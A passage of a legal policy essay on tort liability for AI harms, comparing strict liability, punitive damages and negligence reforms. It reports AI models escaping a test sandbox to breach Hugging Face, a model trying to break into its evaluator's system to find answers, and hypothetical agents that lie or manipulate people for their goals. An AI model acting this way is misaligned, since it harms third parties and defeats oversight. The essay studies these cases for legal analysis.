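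The developer's own duty of care would reduce this effect, because a victim of one of the ten attacks could argue that a careful company would have checked identities. Some of the effect would remain, because she would have to prove that the developer was careless and the other victims would not.

The result is similarly odd when a company offers several chatbots. One might learn that a user is suicidal, and a week later another, unaware of this, might give her dangerous information. The second chatbot was not careless given what it knew, so the company is less exposed to liability than if she had used the same chatbot both times. Ramakrishnan thinks liability should depend on whether the company could have passed on the warning.

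### Consent and loyalty

The most basic objection is that software cannot be a legal agent, because it cannot consent to act for a principal or owe the principal loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents at common law. It also quotes Shawn Bayern, who thinks that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected action by algorithms, and Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency law stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most difficulty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes using agency law as a guide to problems that the makers of AI agents should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority, rather than applying it to the agents directly.

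Huberman replies that the law requires consent and loyalty because a human agent has interests of her own. She must therefore choose to work for someone else, and the law must stop her from putting herself first. Huberman argues that neither safeguard is necessary for a machine that has no interests of its own. Lior admits that the analogy is imperfect but says that what matters is the strict liability rule behind it, which she would keep even if readers rejected the comparison with employees.

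Borrowing only the liability rule from employment law has parallels elsewhere. New York, for example, makes a car's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with the owner's permission, even if the driver has never worked for the owner. But New York did this by statute, so a judge who borrows the rule for software cannot claim merely to be applying employment law, and has to justify making companies pay without fault.

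Huberman's reply also depends on the machine having no aims except its deployer's. This is more true of a self-driving car that misjudges a bend than of an AI agent that has started pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Lior concedes that if AI systems outgrow their purpose of serving people, they will no longer be our agents and the law will need another analogy.

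## The proposal to treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Many problems with the employment analogy arise because software is not a person and cannot commit a tort. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities avoids these problems because the activity, training or running a model, is the developer's own. A court can view that activity roughly as it views blasting.

The doctrine is old but still in use. Maine's highest court adopted it in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), a dispute over whether blasting had damaged a family's property. Whether the doctrine can cover a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) depends first on which Restatement the court follows.

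### The two Restatement tests

Most courts use section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977), which lists six factors. Each gives both sides something to say about frontier AI.

| Factor in section 520 | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Models have deceived people and broken into computers | Most uses harm nobody |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | A model might help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid | Most lawsuits so far concern one victim or a few |
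| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Developers cannot fully predict or control their models | Known precautions reduce the risk considerably |
| The activity is not in common use | Few companies train frontier models | Very many people use them |
| The place is inappropriate | A model with internet access can do harm almost anywhere | A data centre is a normal place to run one |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Few people have a good reason to design a pathogen | The same model may also diagnose diseases |

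No single factor is enough, and a claimant does not need all six. Henson explains that most courts start with the third, whether reasonable care would remove the danger, because negligence law can deal with a danger of that kind. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. The court was classifying the activity of shipping the chemical, so the chemical's own danger was not enough for strict liability.

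Henson applies the factors to software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study found that the software overlooked many seriously ill Black patients because it predicted medical costs, and less money had been spent on their care. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Henson counts three factors in favour of strict liability, including the inability to eliminate the risk. However, the manufacturer and the researchers cut the bias by 84% when they changed what the software predicted. Negligence therefore seems to fit this case better than strict liability, and Henson accepts that a court might find the harm foreseeable.

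Section 20 of the Third Restatement, reproduced in a Lewis & Clark Law School course handout, has a shorter test with two conditions. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The drafters dropped the activity's value to the community as a factor, which helps claimants. But common use defeats the claim outright, whereas under the older test it is only one factor.

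The first condition does not require the claimant to show that catastrophe is likely, because a small chance of an enormous loss can be "highly significant". It is harder to prove that the risk would remain despite reasonable care. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that monitoring software and ordinary product controls would have helped a great deal, which suggests that much of the risk was avoidable. A claimant would have to rely on the dangerous behaviour that no available method can reliably prevent.

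A claimant must also decide whether to argue that the abnormally dangerous activity is training the AI or running it. Fewer people train models, so training more easily meets the requirement that the activity not be in common use. But training a model on a company's own computers injures no outsider unless something gets out. Running an AI agent with internet access is more directly connected to the injury, but many more people do it.

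### What has to be foreseeable

The word "foreseeable" in section 20 refers to the risk of the activity as a whole, so a claimant harmed by emergent behaviour does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular act. A blasting company cannot say which stone will hit which roof, but it is still strictly liable because people know that blasting throws stones. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to exploit security flaws can foresee break-ins without knowing which website its AI agents will attack.

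*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives some evidence that this general danger was known by late July. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that a model tried to break into the institute's testing system to find the answers to an impossible task.

The rule does not cover kinds of danger that nobody could have known about. It also excludes harm unrelated to what makes the activity dangerous, as in the mink farm case, and purely financial loss, because section 20 covers only physical harm.

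Henson would reverse part of this with a revised test for AI, which drops common use and place and adds a factor that favours strict liability when nobody could have foreseen the harm despite taking reasonable care. That factor alone could be enough for a court to impose strict liability. She imagines a bone-cancer scanner that identifies patients' race from X-rays, without being instructed to, and misdiagnoses Black patients more often. Researchers have found that AI can identify race from medical images, but could not explain how.

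Her change would fill a gap, since nobody can take precautions against a danger they cannot discover. But it would make a developer strictly liable for harm it could not have foreseen, and liable only for negligence for harm it should have foreseen. Many people would find the reverse fairer. A court could reach some of the same cases without changing the test by treating a model's known unpredictability, combined with its power to do serious damage, as the foreseeable danger.

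### Who would pay, and for which harms

Porcaro would make the company hosting the model and the user jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole sum from either. The main advantage is that judges and juries would not have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer does. This would save work mainly in later cases, once a higher court had settled whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, because settling that requires a court to decide how much risk would remain if everyone were careful.

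Porcaro calls the OpenAI breach "a perfect example" because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But having few safeguards is evidence of carelessness, so a court could treat the breach as a matter of negligence, like the leaking tank car. Porcaro also admits that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, while the breach involved stolen data and financial loss. Courts would have to extend the doctrine to cover the breach.

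OpenAI was both host and user in that case. In other cases, the host and user may have little control over what went wrong. In the variant of the party example where the stranger's lungs are injured, the woman who wanted balloons could owe all the damages, even though she could not have retrained the model. If the host is a cloud company that only rents out computers, it may know nothing about the task.

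The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, takes the opposite approach in its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would make only frontier developers liable. It would exempt independent hosts, deployers and users, though victims could still sue them under other laws. Developers could not make their customers agree to reimburse them. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories and they have no access to it.

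The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so no court would have to apply section 520 or section 20. It covers a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and whose model is capable of catastrophic harm. Such harm means at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses
- more than $1 billion in property damage
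- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California's section 1714.46 bars only the first argument. The developer of a model whose weights anyone can download would have slightly more protection, because it would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

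The thresholds confine the rule to disasters, but they also have strange effects. Families of people killed in a single accident would have to prove negligence or a defect if 99 people died, but not if 100 did. Deaths involving any of a developer's models are also added together over twelve months, so a hundred unconnected suicides could qualify. The first family to sue might then not know for months which rule applied to its case.

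Paul Ohm's advice to Congress avoids this problem. According to Liu, Ohm asked lawmakers at the September Senate hearing to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill even one person, or harm critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would probably not qualify unless Congress defined critical infrastructure broadly enough to include a website for sharing AI models.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

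Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, likewise wants developers to be strictly liable, because courts in negligence cases usually examine the precautions someone took, not whether they should have carried out the activity at all. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects that courts also won't examine the decision to deploy a poorly understood model. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can already find it careless to release a model that nobody can make safe.

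Some catastrophes would cost far more than any company or insurer could pay, and the worst might leave no courts to hear a claim. Even under strict liability, a developer has little financial reason to worry about the part of a loss that it will never have to pay. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to compensation in near-miss cases, to make the developer pay for having risked a larger disaster. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and the drug makes them seriously ill. They can sue for their injuries, but the case is also evidence that the system would deceive people, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

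Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a model creates a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million.

Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model causes a smaller, related harm that does reach court. To make the developer bear the larger risk, each such case must carry an extra

$10 million ÷ 0.02 = $500 million,

on top of compensation for the victims. Before deployment, the developer then faces an expected punitive bill of 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. It has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger, even though it could never have paid for the catastrophe.

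The method works only if near misses are fairly common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with disasters up to 1,000 times larger than the greatest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the limit falls to ten times that loss. In the example, near misses are 200 times as likely as the catastrophe. If they were only ten times as likely, the extra award would rise to $10 billion, which many developers could not pay either.

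A developer might also reduce the number of near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it adds a filter that catches small deceptions, which cuts the chance of a near miss from 2% to 0.5% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%. If the award stays at $500 million, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $10 million to $2.5 million. Weil acknowledged this problem in an online discussion. The proposed remedy is to award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A filter that only hid the symptoms would not count as reducing that risk.

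This requires the court to estimate a lot. Nobody can measure a very small chance of an event that has never happened, and if the court estimates 0.01% when the true figure is 0.1%, the award should be ten times larger. Weil wants researchers to develop better ways to assess such risks.

Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or reckless indifference, but Weil would award them for a risk that even a careful developer might create. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug-trial victims received $5 million in compensation, an extra $500 million would be 100 times that amount. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have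 done much more harm. Weil's supporters could cite that decision, although the defendant in that case had acted in bad faith.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests that legislation could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund and require developers to buy liability insurance. A Harvard College notice (2026) for a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

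Henson also proposes insurance, but her aim is to pay victims quickly while still letting the industry grow. Her model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which each nuclear operator buys its own cover and all operators share any accident costs above that cover, up to a limit. Weil thinks a limit on liability makes sense only if the main aim is compensation, because it removes the deterrent against the worst catastrophes, where deterrence matters most.

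### Common use and the exclusion of sellers

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could accept proposals like these under existing doctrine. One reason is that the activity will become harder to call uncommon as more developers become able to build models with dangerous capabilities.

The Third Restatement's comments treat the distribution of gas and electricity as common even where one company does all of it, because the mains and wires reach most homes. A judge could easily say the same about a chatbot that many people use. This weakens the argument that training frontier models is uncommon because only a few companies do it. That argument likens training to running a nuclear reactor, which is uncommon even though nearly all households use electricity.

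Steven Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. The requirement appears to have originated in the first Restatement, and Shavell finds the justifications for it unconvincing. Henson points to an existing exception. The Second Restatement makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though flying is common, partly because people below have nowhere to take shelter. Many courts have not followed this rule, which makes it a weak precedent for AI.

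Courts also seldom apply the rule to companies that merely sell something dangerous. For example, they see the danger of a gun in its use, not its sale. The Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions cite a ruling that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, is not abnormally dangerous.

This objection is stronger against some developers than others. A company that publishes a model's weights resembles the chemical manufacturer, since other people decide how to use the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers is still carrying on the activity when the harm occurs, and if it runs the model only for itself, it has not sold anything. Strict liability for dangerous activities is therefore easiest to apply to internal deployment, where product liability is weakest.

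### Where dangerous capabilities begin

Strict liability for everything a model does would be far too broad. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency. Hardly anyone would hold the developer liable just because its model taught him. Supporters could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and apply negligence law to useful ones, such as sending emails.

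Many capabilities fall between these two. If attacking a power company's network without human help is abnormally dangerous, a court must decide whether finding flaws in sophisticated software is too, and then whether finding them in simple software is. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to decide is to compare the risk of releasing each capability with the reasons for releasing it, as a jury already does in a negligence case.

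Once attackers have several powerful hacking models, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, because defenders could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A developer could then be strictly liable for a release that made the public safer overall.

The Future of Life Institute's bill handles part of this problem by applying only after a model has caused a catastrophe, when nobody needs to argue about whether it was capable of one. The computing threshold is also easy to apply, but it does not measure danger. A company might train an equally dangerous model with less computing power and escape the rule. A developer deciding whether to release a model still has to guess whether it could cause a catastrophe.

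### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection is economic. Under strict liability, a developer is liable for all the harm its model causes but does not receive all the benefit, so it may withhold a model that would be good for society as a whole.

For example, suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of common medicines. The answers are worth $50 million a year to users and to hospitals that treat fewer poisonings (all figures are invented), but the developer earns only $5 million from them. A few people use the answers to harm themselves, causing losses of $8 million that no sensible precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $8 million to earn $5 million, so it would make the chatbot refuse such questions, and society would lose a net benefit of $42 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing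 and the chatbot would continue to answer, but the people harmed would not be compensated.

Negligence can produce the opposite mistake. If the answers were worth only $6 million in total, the service would do more harm than good, but the developer would still earn its $5 million and keep it running unless a jury found that offering it at all was careless.

Shavell proposes combining strict liability with subsidies. The developer pays for the harm, and the government pays the developer for benefits that go to other people. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that produce such benefits. In the first example, any subsidy above $3 million a year would make it worthwhile to keep answering.

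Ramakrishnan replies that the subsidy would have to be tied to the answers themselves. If the government paid the company to develop AI, the company could take the money and still make the chatbot refuse, because each refusal would reduce its liability. A suitable scheme would require officials to value thousands of separate capabilities, and Congress is unlikely to create one soon. Until it does, a court that chooses strict liability has to accept that chatbots will refuse.

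Weil also answers that customers can pay higher prices if AI is worth more than the harm it does. This works for benefits that customers value and can afford, but not for the hospitals in the example, which pay the developer nothing. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as a product that liability has probably driven from the market despite its large benefits to the public.

This objection is weaker against the narrower proposals. A rule confined to catastrophes would rarely apply to the medicine chatbot, so its developer would have little reason to make it refuse to give medical advice. The objection is stronger against Ohm's proposal, which covers even a single death, because useful medical advice will occasionally contribute to one.

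### Calo's forecast

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Calo thinks liability for carelessness could still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

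Calo is probably right about most states, because the Second Restatement lets a judge count an activity's usefulness against strict liability. A judge who follows the Third Restatement should not weigh usefulness, but could still reject strict liability by finding that AI is in common use. State legislatures and Congress do not have to follow either test, so strict liability is more likely to come from a statute.

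## The proposal to keep negligence and infer carelessness from malfunction

If courts reject strict liability, as Calo expects, most people harmed by AI will have to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the basic rule for all frontier AI, whereas Abraham and Sharkey would use it only in some settings. But Ramakrishnan accepts that current negligence law gives little to people who lose only money or suffer only distress, and that it can make carelessness expensive to prove. The proposal contains one reform for each problem, and judges could make both without legislation.

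### What negligence already covers

A claimant in negligence does not have to show that anyone sold the model or identify whom it was acting for. Under the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including a company that runs a model only for its own use, must ordinarily take reasonable care.

It also includes a company that stores a model insecurely. Suppose an employee steals the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and people die. Courts sometimes hesitate to hold a careless company liable for a criminal's act, but less so when the criminal stole something very dangerous from it. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001, the Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

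If a developer publishes a model's weights without testing the model, and it encourages a teenager to harm himself, his family can sue even if the developer had no commercial motive. A court could still exempt open releases on policy grounds.

Poor monitoring is also simpler to address in negligence. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses a separate model, which it never sells, to watch its chatbots for misuse. The monitoring model misses a cyberattack. Lawyers in a product claim would have to argue about whether the monitor was a component of the chatbot, while the jury in a negligence claim would only have to decide whether the company watched its chatbots carefully enough.

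However, the general duty protects people's bodies and property. If an AI agent enters a company's database, damages nothing and leaves the company with a large bill for investigating the intrusion, negligence law probably offers no compensation.

### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this "remedial black holes". Examples include fraud, false imprisonment, and a chatbot's sexual conversations with a child that cause severe distress but no physical injury.

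If courts closed the gaps with a general duty not to cause distress or financial loss, that duty would cover far too much. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users grieved as if a friend had died, and a general duty might have let them sue. Even a duty not to help others commit fraud would expose a programming teacher to lawsuits whenever a former pupil cheated someone online.

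The proposed duty is narrower and would require a developer to take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. If an agent committed fraud, the victim would still have to show that the developer was careless, whereas under respondeat superior the developer might be liable merely because its agent committed the fraud. Courts could impose lighter duties on data suppliers and commercial testing firms, perhaps making them liable only for gross negligence, and could exempt non-profit testers altogether.

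Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why judges could take this step. The weakest is that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result. It is weak because the victim of a fraud will rarely have relied on the promise. A better reason is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to deceive, and so is much closer to the agent's fraud than the teacher is to the pupil's.

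The most useful precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee defrauded an outsider, and New York's highest court let the victim sue the bank for negligent supervision, even though the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was likely to commit fraud. An AI developer, however, may know only that models in general sometimes deceive people. The parallel would be much closer if the developer's own tests had shown the model in question lying.

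Recent statutes make the risk harder to dismiss. California and New York require large developers to plan for catastrophes in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime for a person. California's list of such crimes includes theft by false pretences. Legislators in both states were not writing for small frauds, but they assumed that a model might commit one.

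Ramakrishnan would also consider borrowing duties from other areas of law. A duty modelled on the federal hacking statute could cover the database intrusion, and one modelled on contract law could help a customer who reasonably relied on an AI agent's offer that did not bind the shop. These are bigger steps, and a judge might prefer to leave hacking to Congress, which already has a bill on it.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

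A duty is of little use to a claimant who cannot afford to prove the developer breached it. Ramakrishnan expects that people harmed by egregious behaviour could usually find the evidence eventually. But the cost of finding it reduces the settlement they can expect and may stop them from suing. Expert witnesses may be hard to find, because many independent specialists used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study unreleased models.

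The second reform builds on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the staff had done wrong, but the court let him recover damages because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

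One American version of the doctrine applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. This test would not help much with AI, since a developer can control a model completely and still have been careful. The Third Restatement's version applies if the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position are negligent. Product liability law has a similar malfunction doctrine. If the steering of a new car locks on its first drive, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

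Ramakrishnan would bring that doctrine into negligence. A claimant who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned would be entitled to have a jury decide her case, and the jury could find the developer careless without hearing any other evidence of carelessness. It would not have to. Courts could define a malfunction in several ways:

- behaviour that would be a serious intentional tort or crime if a person did it
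- behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or the public
- behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model

They could also leave the word undefined at first, as early product cases did with "defect".

In a stronger version, a malfunction would shift the burden of proof, so the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer showed that it had probably taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks even the weaker version would largely solve the problem. Hiller and Sewell, in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, also propose that courts use presumptions to deal with harm from AI.

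Some judges may not need a new doctrine for simple cases. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data.

### A sales agent that lies

A dealer in second-hand boats uses an AI sales agent supplied by a large developer. A customer asks about a boat's engine. The agent has just read an inspection report that says the engine needs replacing, but it has a sales target to meet, so it tells her the engine has been rebuilt. She overpays by $9,000. The dealer has gone bankrupt, so she sues the developer. Proving that the developer's testing was inadequate would cost her $60,000 in experts and document searches.

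| Rule | Her claim against the developer |
|---|---|
| Present negligence law | Fails, even if the developer ran no tests, because her loss is purely financial |
| Wider duty only | Could succeed, but she would spend $60,000 to recover $9,000 |
| Malfunction inference only | Fails, because the developer still owed her no duty |
| Both reforms | The record of the conversation gets her to a jury, which may decide either way |
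| Both reforms, with the burden shifted | Succeeds unless the developer proves it took reasonable care |

She therefore needs both reforms. She must also prove causation, but she could rely on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). In that case, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

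The new duty under the first reform would not apply if the agent had simply misread the inspection report, because its statement would then have been a mistake and not a fraud. The customer would still lose the same $9,000 but recover nothing. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to argue that its agent was confused, and the case might depend on whether the agent's recorded reasoning mentioned the engine.

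### What the developer can say in reply

The developer could show that the dealer had instructed the agent to hide faults. It could also produce evidence that it had tested the model for deception with the best available methods, or argue that further precautions would have cost more than the harm they would have prevented. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed.

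A more difficult argument is that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did. Weil thinks this would defeat a negligence claim, but Ramakrishnan again answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that made this argument would be admitting that it had released something it could not control, and might face punitive damages.

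This is convincing when the developer knew that a serious risk remained, but less so when the known risk was small. Ramakrishnan quotes Lord Reid, a judge in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. But the woman in that case, who was hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, lost because balls had left the ground so rarely that the club did not have to guard against it. A developer would have a stronger case than the club if researchers had never described the kind of harm that occurred.

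Inferring carelessness from a malfunction is also harder to justify when care makes little difference. Suppose one developer in five is careless, all developers make the same number of sales, and the careless ones' agents commit 10 frauds per million sales (the figures are invented). If careful developers' agents commit only 1, the chance that a given fraud came from a careless developer is

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%.

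If the best available methods reduce the number only to 8, the chance is

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8) ≈ 24%.

In the second case, a jury that infers carelessness from the fraud alone will usually be wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have revealed the risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But it is also possible that no available precaution would have revealed the risk, and this is the most likely explanation when the behaviour was truly unforeseeable.

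### Strict liability under another name?

Ramakrishnan concedes that the inference would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice. Something similar happened in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944). A bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the Supreme Court of California let the jury infer that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought the inference was a roundabout way of imposing liability without negligence. He wanted the court to impose it openly, which it did in 1963.

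The rule still differs from strict liability because a developer with good evidence of care can win, though how often is uncertain. Juries usually give a verdict without reasons, so an appeal court may be unable to tell whether they weighed the developer's tests or just thought that somebody should pay. If a chatbot has urged a child to kill himself, few juries will give the test results much weight, and the rule will probably work much like strict liability. In the boat case, the developer would have a real chance of winning, at least under the weaker version.

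Another objection is that claimants who do not have to prove what went wrong will investigate less, so the public will learn less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan expects claimants to keep investigating, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week.

### Professional standards for AI engineers

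In a malpractice case, the court judges a doctor by what other doctors customarily do. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers whether courts should judge the people who build AI models the same way. His essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argues for shifting attention from AI systems to their builders.

Choi explains that a professional standard is different from ordinary reasonable care, although people often assume that it is stricter. The jury in an ordinary case may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless, but in a malpractice case it may ask only whether the defendant departed from customary practice. A practice can count as customary even if most of the profession dislikes it. Choi thinks this deference to custom makes sense when the work depends on uncertain judgement, bad results are unavoidable even with competent work, and society cannot do without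 the service.

AI development meets the first two conditions fairly well. Engineers choose many training settings by trial and error, and some harmful errors are inevitable. In 2024, Choi was not persuaded that AI had become essential, and therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. A review in Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, agreed. Ramakrishnan cites Choi's article as suggesting a professional standard, but Choi recommends one only for later, and only for questions on which experts still disagree. Where experts agree, ordinary reasonable care would apply.

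Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, thinks that a new legal standard would achieve little unless AI engineering became a real profession. Under Sharma's proposal, AI engineers would need a licence to build commercial products, would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards, and could lose the licence for malpractice. Sharma points to the hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19, some built, tested and put into use within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors and concluded that none of the tools they studied was ready for patients. The field's immaturity makes Choi cautious about a professional standard, but Sharma sees it as the reason to create a profession that can develop one.

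### Reasonable care while practice is still forming

Axios notes that negligence is harder to prove while norms of AI safety are still emerging. This is less of a problem under ordinary negligence law, which requires reasonable care, than under a malpractice rule, which requires only customary care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had none, but the court still held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If no developer tests sales agents for fraud, the boat buyer could still win under ordinary negligence law but would probably lose under a malpractice rule.

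The jury would still need something to compare the developer with. The federal government's AI Risk Management Framework offers limited help because it is voluntary and, as Choi points out, not a checklist. Test results are more promising. Choi thinks that error rates could eventually provide better evidence of an AI developer's care than anything available for ordinary software, but warns that models often perform worse in real use than in tests.

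Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution, if at least one comparable developer used that precaution and it might have prevented the catastrophe. A developer could therefore be penalised because a single competitor was more careful. This is almost the opposite of a malpractice rule, which lets a doctor defend herself by pointing to a respectable minority who work as she does.

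## The same breach judged under each rule

No court has decided whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face anything for the July breach, and perhaps none will. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The answers here are therefore inferences from the rules, and a judge could reasonably disagree with several of them.

Suppose Hugging Face changes its mind and sues OpenAI to recover the $2 million (an invented figure) it spent on forensic specialists, rebuilt servers and staff time. The outcome under each rule depends on whether a company like Hugging Face can sue, whether the rule covers this kind of loss, whether OpenAI can win by showing that the act was unforeseeable, and what Hugging Face would have to prove.

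### The breach as it happened

Hugging Face can sue in negligence, but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that this caused the breach. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, thinks the facts begin to look like carelessness because OpenAI chose to switch off the safeguards, the test environment failed to contain the models, and the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, adds that the models got out through a flaw in the system for installing software packages, which was a deliberate opening to the outside. OpenAI could argue that nobody foresaw this flaw, but the purpose of isolating a model during hacking tests is to stop it from hacking other systems.

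OpenAI could also blame Hugging Face's security, as section 1714.46 allows. OpenAI says its models used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Cameron points out that Hugging Face's disclosure describes two ways of running code through its dataset software but doesn't describe either as previously unknown. If one of them was a documented feature, a jury might put some of the fault on Hugging Face for leaving it open. But OpenAI would then find it harder to argue that the attack took unprecedented skill.

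The main obstacle to a negligence claim is that most of the $2 million is pure economic loss. California's highest court refused to compensate local businesses for such losses in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Hugging Face could reply that the intruders damaged its servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which Ramakrishnan cites, the same court held that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. Running code as an administrator is a more serious interference than sending emails, so Hugging Face has a reasonable argument, though it might fail.

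The federal and California hacking statutes both let a computer's owner recover the cost of investigating an intrusion, but the federal act requires intent and the California act requires knowledge. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is exposed to liability when the intruder is an autonomous AI agent. The only appeal ruling that comes close was issued on 5 August. Independent Tribune reports that a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal act against Perplexity's shopping agent, contrary to the trial judge's view in March. The ruling is of limited help here because that agent was acting for human users, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

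Hugging Face therefore has evidence of carelessness, but its loss is not the type that negligence law covers. The hacking statutes cover that loss but require intent, of which Hugging Face has no clear evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests a duty of care modelled on the federal hacking statute, under which Hugging Face would have to prove only carelessness and could recover the cost of dealing with the intrusion.

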